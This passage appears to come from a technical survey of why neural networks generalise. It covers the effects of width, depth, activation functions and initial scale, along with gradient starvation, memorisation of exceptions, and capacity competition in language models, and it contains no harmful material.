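In a very wide linear network with two layers, each entry of the product is the sum of many independent random terms. The four entries then behave like independent normal random numbers, so selecting only the networks that fit the three known entries leaves the distribution of the fourth unchanged. If we instead multiply many small random matrices, one direction usually dominates the product, so the product is close to rank one and the missing entry is usually close to 1. Gradient descent from small enough weights also brings the missing entry near 1, even in a wide network, because the strongest direction in the residual grows first and fits all three known entries before the other direction becomes noticeable.

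The effects of width and depth depend on the task, though. The table shows how each affected random sampling's performance on new data.

| Setting | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, proofs | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein, up to 32 images | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues, 30 to 600 images | Usually better | Mixed |

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, gradient descent improved with width but sampling hardly changed, so they attribute the gain to the optimiser. One possible reason, from theories of competition between hidden units, is that a wider network starts with more candidate units and gradient descent can enlarge the best of them. Greater depth consistently made sampling perform worse, and it either made gradient descent perform worse or left it about the same, so they attribute its effect to the architecture.

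Chiang's team had reported that width also helps guessing when networks have equal losses. Peleg and Hein found that this depends on how one adjusts the loss for the size of the weights. Wider networks did better under Chiang's adjustment, but they did worse under one based on how steeply the output can change with the input. When Peleg and Hein compared all the networks that fit the training data, which avoids choosing an adjustment, width made little difference to guessing.

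The matrix result is consistent with Madhow and Wang's theorem. Their upper bound on the error gets weaker as width grows, so for a fixed number of examples it eventually guarantees nothing. The bound also gets weaker with depth, but the actual error can fall even as the bound rises.

### Changing the activation function

The activation function $\sigma$ is also part of the architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that help networks generalise on particular tasks. They represented each candidate as straight line segments joining about 50 adjustable points. They trained a network with the candidate fixed, then adjusted the points to improve the network's performance on held-out examples. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data to avoid fitting the function to a single training run.

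In image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended with a smoother version of it. When the same networks had to predict the class number as a quantity instead of choosing a class, learned activation functions with irregular shapes gave clearly better accuracy. The networks that used them computed more complex functions, meaning that the output varied more along straight lines between training examples. Learned activation functions also closed the usual gap between neural networks and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and removed the delay before generalisation in grokking tasks.

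These experiments show that the preference for simple functions in ReLU networks is neither fixed nor always useful. They don't separate the two explanations, because the activation function affects both the number of weight settings that compute a function and the gradients during training. In Tian's theory of modular addition, for example, a linear hidden unit learns nothing from the data, while a squaring unit can learn waves. Teney and colleagues point to more decisive evidence for the architecture, which is that untrained networks already tend to compute simple functions.

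### Changing only the starting scale

The scale of the starting weights provides a cleaner test, because it can affect gradient descent without changing which classifications random weights produce. Xu and Ziyin found that larger starting weights reduced a ResNet's accuracy on new images. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) examines how this effect depends on the rest of the training procedure. The team trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied the starting scale from 0.1 to 2.5.

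With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy on new images fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Accuracy on the training images was above 99.5 per cent throughout. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left the difference almost unchanged. The volume hypothesis alone does not predict this drop, because the network's normalisation largely cancels the scale of its weights when it computes an output.

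However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer feedback, because part of the lost accuracy may come from the weights changing direction more slowly. In a normalised network, a step at a given learning rate turns large weights much less than small ones. Making the weights 25 times larger reduces the relative size of a step by a factor of about 625.

The dependence on scale is also not universal. When Das and colleagues replaced gradient descent with Adam, average accuracy varied by only 4.3 points between starting scales. Raising gradient descent's learning rate tenfold and using strong weight decay reduced the variation to 0.3 points. With a standard, well-tuned procedure that also used momentum and artificially varied images, accuracy was 94.2 per cent at both small and large starting scales. Practical training can erase the effect of the starting scale, but this doesn't mean it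 samples fitting networks at random. To test that, researchers would need to know how well a typical network that fits tens of thousands of images generalises, and guessing weights at random cannot produce such a network.

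## When does the feedback strengthen the wrong feature, or keep both?

Gradient descent most strengthens the feature that reduces training error fastest, and feedback between layers widens that feature's lead. Neither process depends on whether the feature works on new data. If a photographer's mark is easier to detect than a horse's mane, the mark can come to dominate the network, just as the useful features did in the earlier calculations.

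The model with separate two-layer paths shows how. Suppose every training example has target 1 and contains two features that predict it. The core feature has size 1 and also works on new data, while the easy feature has size 2 and does not. Let $C$ and $E$ be their contributions to the output. Doubling a feature's size doubles its push, so

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=4Er,\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}=2Cr,\qquad r=1-C-E$$

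If both contributions in the two-layer model start at 0.0001, they end at $E=0.99$ and $C=0.01$. The shared and private features split in the same proportions earlier, but here the useful feature has the smaller contribution. A one-layer model that starts at zero ends at $E=0.8$ and $C=0.2$. If the easy feature points the wrong way on a new example, both models get the sign of the answer wrong, but the two-layer model has also learned almost nothing about the core feature.

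### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect. In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already reduced the error. Here features, rather than units, compete through the residual.

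Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, studied the effect in classifiers trained with cross-entropy. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let an example's margin $m$ be the output multiplied by the label. The example then pushes on the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

This factor is 0.5 at the start, when the output is near zero, and 0.007 once the margin reaches 5. If the easy feature alone produces that margin, the example then has almost no effect on what else the network learns.

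Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network of 500 ReLU units to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the training points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not bring back the curved boundary.

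The formal definition compares networks at the end of training. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

which means that making feature $i$ stronger leaves the network less responsive to feature $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is slightly coupled. Their proof assumes the lazy regime, so starvation does not require layer feedback. The two-path calculation suggests that feedback makes it worse.

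They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs. The penalty stops the easy feature from producing ever larger margins, so the examples keep contributing to the gradient. In their equations, the penalty removes the coupling between features altogether, and in the experiment the network learned a curved boundary again.

Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works on new data, starving the weaker ones keeps the network from fitting accidental patterns, as in the calculations where a shared feature suppressed private ones. Nothing in the training equations distinguishes this case from one where starvation does harm.

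### Memorising the exceptions

A misleading feature usually fails on some training examples, and these exceptions could force the network to learn a better feature. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) showed how memorising those examples removes that pressure.

They give the example of telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. In their model, the background matches the animal in 90 per cent of training examples but only half of test examples, and the background feature is five times as strong as the animal feature. A classifier with no hidden units first learns the background, which leaves large errors on the exceptions. If the inputs contain only these two features, it can correct these errors only by using the animal feature, and it eventually generalises well. But if each example also has its own random noise, the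 classifier can use the noise to memorise the exceptions and keeps relying on the background.

Bayat and colleagues proved both outcomes for very large training sets and weak weight decay. With enough noise dimensions and a strong enough background feature, the classifier labels every training example correctly but predicts the background on every new one, so its test accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

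A simplified version with the squared loss shows that neither the misleading background nor the memorising is enough to cause the failure alone. Give the animal feature size 1, the background size 5 and each example a private feature. Starting from zero, gradient flow finds the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Let $c$ be the animal's contribution to the correct output. The background contributes $b$ when it matches the label and $-b$ when it does not, and the private features supply the rest. If $\kappa$ is the number of training examples divided by the squared size of a private feature, then

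$$c=\kappa\,(1-c-0.8\,b),\qquad \frac{b}{25}=\kappa\,\big(0.8\,(1-c)-b\big)$$

The output on a new example with the wrong background is $c-b$, and the answer is correct if this is positive.

| $\kappa$ | Animal, $c$ | Background, $b$ | New example with the wrong background | The same model without a background feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 | 0.50 |
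| 10 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| No private features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model gives wrong answers only when it has both a background feature and private features, and only while $\kappa$ is below about 2.1. Without a background feature, memorising makes the output smaller but leaves its sign correct, and if there are no private features, the exceptions push the background's contribution to zero. More data removes the errors in this model, because memorising each additional exception requires another private weight, while the animal feature fits all of them.

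The same pattern appears in larger networks. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, standard training reached 95.6 per cent accuracy overall but 47.2 per cent on the worst group of images. Bayat and colleagues then gave more weight to examples that a second model got wrong without having trained on them. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 90.5 per cent, while overall accuracy fell to 92.4 per cent. On two text datasets, accuracy on the worst group improved by only about five to seven percentage points. Giving exceptions more weight therefore helps, but the method also changes how much each group counts in training, so the results don't prove that memorising caused the original errors.

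### An optimal strength of feature learning

Smaller starting weights strengthen feature learning, which helped generalisation in most of the earlier theories. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, found that feature learning can be too strong. They multiplied the outputs of image classifiers by a constant and divided the learning rate by the same constant, so smaller constants strengthened feature learning. They trained four networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, until training accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

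Every network did best at an intermediate strength. In one of them, reducing the constant from its usual value of 1 to 1/16 raised the best accuracy on new images from 53.57 to 59.76 per cent, but reducing it further lowered accuracy. Choosing the right setting mattered more when the images varied in more ways. Yeom and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of dogs by changing how many of the image generator's random inputs were active.

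Their theory concerns a two-layer ReLU network that separates two noisy clusters centred at $s$ and $-s$, where $s$ has length 1. As in Boursier and Flammarion's theory, the units turn before they grow. Those that respond to one class turn towards the average of its training examples, and smaller starting weights give them more time to do so. But the average is not the true centre. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions and $n$ examples in the class, the angle $\phi$ between them is given approximately by

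$$\tan\phi=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and equal numbers of dimensions and examples, the angle is 27 degrees. Yeom and colleagues use the term "over-alignment" for the error that results from staying too close to the training average. With larger starting weights, the units stop turning earlier and their final directions are less constrained, which allows overfitting. The theorem splits the network's excess error into over-alignment and overfitting, and bounds the overfitting part. As the starting weights shrink, the over-alignment part can only grow, while the bound on overfitting falls.

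The theorem does not fully explain the experimental results. It assumes that any two training examples from the same class point in broadly similar directions and that examples from opposite classes point in broadly opposite ones. The trade-off between an error term and a bound also does not prove that the total error is lowest at an intermediate value, although the researchers' simulations did find such a minimum. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, the training average is the best estimate of the true centre that the class's examples allow, so it is unclear why moving away from that estimate should help on average. The theory's prediction about the size of the best output constant is better supported. The constant should be inversely proportional to the network's width and to the square of the number of training examples, and measurements in five-layer image classifiers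 closely followed this rule.

### Learning in useless directions

Features can also get worse without memorising. In *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, Demir and Doğan trained a network on inputs that were mostly noise that did not affect the target. The network saw each training example only once, so it gained nothing from storing individual examples. It generalised better when they froze the directions of the useless part of its weights.

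At each step, all the units adjust their weights along the same input, including its noisy part. The size and sign of each unit's adjustment depend on the error and on that unit's outgoing weight, so units with similar outgoing weights pick up similar noise. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and a similar number of units, the strongest shared direction accounted for about 5.5 per cent of the variance in the useless part of the incoming weights and was 40 per cent as large as the useful part. Halving the size of the network hardly changed the share, so it was not caused by having too few units.

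A small amount of shared noise can do considerable harm because, unlike noise that differs between units, it doesn't cancel when the network adds up the units' outputs. Averaging 1,000 units reduces the variance of the independent noise to about 0.1 per cent of its value in one unit. The shared part remains at 5.5 per cent, more than 50 times as much, unless the outgoing weights cancel it.

The freezing experiment used 300 inputs and 300 ReLU units. The useful parts of the weights grew at about the same rate as in ordinary training, so faster learning of the useful directions does not explain the improvement. A version with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300 did equally well. However, freezing also stopped the useless parts from growing, so the gain need not come from removing the shared noise. The method also requires knowing the useful directions in advance, and a useless direction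 might become useful if the task later changes.

In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) distinguish the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features, which they measure by how much the features improve performance. They tested existing theories of feature learning, found that these mostly capture strength, and concluded that they are not yet a sufficient basis for explaining generalisation. In Demir and Doğan's simulations, for example, larger weight changes in useless directions count as stronger feature learning but increase the error.

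### Learning a rule and storing facts

Memorising is sometimes part of the task. In the rules-and-facts model by Farné and colleagues, a network has to apply a rule to new inputs and also remember training labels that follow no rule. Their theory gives exact conditions under which a network with fixed hidden features can do both.

The number of inputs limits how many facts a classifier without hidden units can store. With the squared loss, it fits all the labels only if there are fewer examples than inputs. The hinge loss, which is zero for examples the classifier already gets right by a clear margin, raises this limit. The limit is then two examples per input if all labels are random, and solving the equation for it gives about 3.8 if 10 per cent are random. Even below the limit, storing the facts damages the rule, because both depend on the same weights.

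An infinitely wide layer of random hidden units removes the limit. In high dimensions, two different random inputs are almost at right angles. Apart from a constant, the similarity between their hidden responses is then approximately

$$K(x,x')\approx\mu_1^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}+\mu_\star^2\,[x=x']$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and the square bracket equals 1 if the inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The first term carries the rule from one example to another. The second acts like a private feature of size $\mu_\star$ for each training example, so the network can store any number of facts as long as $\mu_\star$ is not zero.

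With the squared loss, one ratio of the two sizes allows the network to recall every fact while learning the rule as well as any network of this kind can. For a fraction $\varepsilon$ of facts, it is

$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}=\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)^{-1/2}$$

The best ratio is 1.03 with 10 per cent facts and 0.44 with 50 per cent, so private features should be relatively larger when there are more facts. It doesn't depend on the number of examples. ReLU units have a ratio of 1.66, and units that apply the S-shaped function erf have a ratio of 3.25. Above the best ratio, the network learns the rule best with some weight penalty, which makes it forget facts. Below the best ratio, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

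Even at the best ratio, networks with fixed features learn the rule slowly. With many examples, quadrupling the training set halves their error, whereas an ideal learner's error would fall to a quarter. Farné and colleagues proved this slower rate for the squared loss and found numerical evidence of it for the hinge loss. Nobody yet knows whether a network that changes its features can match the ideal rate and still remember the facts.

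They did test whether learned features ease the conflict. Their training set had 6,144 photographs, with correct labels for the cats and dogs and random labels for 1,228 cars. After training image classifiers without weight decay, they froze the hidden features and refitted the output layer with penalties of different strengths. With random features, the output layer that best separated new cats from dogs got many of the cars' random labels wrong. With features from a two-layer network, the best output layer for cats and dogs did better on both tasks but still got some of the cars wrong. With features from a four-layer network, its output matched the random label of every car.

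Learned features can therefore support both tasks, although the experiment doesn't show how training produced them or whether depth was the cause. Cars also look very different from cats and dogs, which probably makes them easier to store separately. The result is consistent with the work on cows and camels, because the exceptional animals there are the examples that reveal the better rule, while the random car labels contain nothing the network could use to improve its rule.

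### A ranking with an exception

An exception can also distort the rule around it. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, trained models to rank items by showing them pairs of neighbours in the ranking. A model that learns that item 1 beats item 2 and item 2 beats item 3 should infer that 1 beats 3. They then added one exception to a ranking of nine items by making item 6 beat item 4. This creates a loop, since 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. The model should remember the loop but still place items 1 to 3 above items 7 to 9.

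For networks with fixed hidden features, Cheng and Lippl solved the task exactly. Each item $j$ gets a rank $r_j$. The output for items $j$ and $k$ is positive if the network predicts that $j$ wins, and equals

$$r_j-r_k\ \text{ for new pairs},\qquad m\,y+(1-m)(r_j-r_k)\ \text{ for training pairs}$$

where $y$ is the correct answer, $+1$ or $-1$. The network combines a general ranking with a separate memory of the training pairs. The strength of the memory is

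$$m=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scaled weight penalty, and $\alpha$ measures how much the hidden features represent particular pairs instead of separate items. For a layer of ReLU units, $\alpha$ is about 0.15, so $m$ is 0.94 when $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.5 when $\lambda = 0.15$.

The ranking and the memory affect each other through the weight penalty. Suppose the ranks must explain every training pair outside the loop, and the memory corrects the rest. The table shows the ranks when the network keeps only the ranks small and when it keeps only the memory small.

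| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ranks | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Smallest memory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

The first row wrongly places item 7 above item 3, and the second places all the items outside the loop correctly. Actual solutions lie between the two. If $\alpha$ is large, memorising is easy and the solution moves towards the first row, so the network remembers the exception but makes mistakes on pairs it has never seen. A stronger weight penalty can cause the same mistakes. It also weakens the memory, and the network starts to get 4 against 5 and 5 against 6 wrong while still remembering that 6 beats 4.

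Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions by training language models with roughly 1 to 4 billion weights on invented sports results and poker hands. The models generally ranked items on the same side of the loop correctly, but ranked items on opposite sides inconsistently. When only the output layer was trainable, a stronger penalty eventually reduced accuracy on items 3 and 7 to below chance, as predicted. Accuracy on items 1 and 3 also fell, but never below chance. The theory seems to account for real errors, although it doesn't describe how hidden features change during training.

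### Can the units be separated?

A network that has learned a rule and memorised exceptions might use different units for each. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tried to separate these units on addition modulo 113. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 17 to 4,097 hidden units on half of all pairs and replaced up to 80 per cent of the training labels with wrong answers.

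Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones, the opposite of what Chatterjee found on MNIST. Liu and Lu also found that networks fitted the wrong labels faster on MNIST when they used the whole training set for every step. They suggest that a wrongly labelled example can have a larger push than a correctly labelled one. So a network may not fit the correct labels first, even though a shared feature has a stronger total push.

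To find the rule inside a trained network, researchers kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's outgoing weights and the same frequency in its incoming weights. With 80 per cent wrong labels, only about 1,280 of the 6,384 training answers were correct. The full network did poorly on new pairs, but the filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on them. The discarded frequencies retained much of the ability to reproduce the wrong labels. The full network had therefore learned the rule, but the memorised answers interfered with its output on new pairs.

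The filter supplies part of the solution, since it is built on the assumption that the rule consists of waves. But the waves must also have matching phases, which the filter does not set. In a network trained with 30 per cent wrong labels, the filtered waves already had matching phases.

Separating whole units worked much less well. Liu and Lu ranked units by how periodic their weights were or by how much they could contribute to the output, then kept the group of top units that did best on held-out pairs. In wide networks, this group shared no units with the group of weak units that could reproduce the wrong labels. Yet keeping only the top units improved accuracy far less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering the top units as well helped further but still fell well short. The rule was spread across many units, and individual units carried parts of both the rule and the memorised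 answers. Theories that classify each unit as generalising or memorising therefore describe such networks poorly.

### Competition in larger language models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested whether competition for limited capacity also determines what language models learn. They began with a small linear network that has to learn many unrelated tasks through one shared hidden layer. If task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data and its $j$th feature has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$, the value of learning that feature is

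$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

They proved that the best network with $N$ hidden units represents the $N$ features with the highest values. In one example, 32 tasks have frequencies proportional to $1/k$ and feature strengths proportional to $1/j^2$. A network with 32 units could represent one feature from each task, but the best solution uses several units for each of the most common tasks and leaves out the eight or nine rarest. The rarest task gets its first feature only when the network has about 45 units. These solutions minimise training loss, so the rare tasks are left out because of the data and the limited capacity, not just because of gradient descent.

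Updates from common tasks can also erase what a network has just learned about a rare one. Common tasks change the shared weights in proportion to their remaining error, which stays large in a small network. A larger network almost solves the common tasks, so they disturb its weights less. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then showing many examples of it at once to keep its overall frequency the same. Small networks learned a little and forgot it before the task returned, while larger ones retained enough to build on.

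They then trained language models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of text. They inserted two artificial tasks into the text, comparison and modular addition, which used 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. Each task had 10,000 pairs, half of them reserved for testing. The frequency of each task ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

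Larger models could learn the tasks from much less frequent exposure than smaller ones. They also did better on the reserved pairs, so they had learned more than the training answers. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed delayed generalisation, and these models contained more of the expected waves. The final loss on the comparison task was higher when its examples came in widely spaced groups than when the same number were evenly spaced, as the forgetting explanation predicts.

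Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task, using the units most involved in that task. The cosine averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.09) in the 20-million-weight model and almost exactly zero (standard deviation 0.02) in the 1-billion-weight model. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task less in the larger model. Random directions overlap less when there are more weights, so size alone may explain part of the difference.

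These results are good evidence that competition and learning in order of frequency carry over from toy models to language models. The linear theory always sets the output layer to its best possible weights, which leaves out the mutual growth of two layers, so the results are not evidence about layer feedback. The inserted tasks were also deliberately unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas most skills that a language model learns overlap with others. Gradients from common tasks could therefore help the model learn a rare task, not only erase it.
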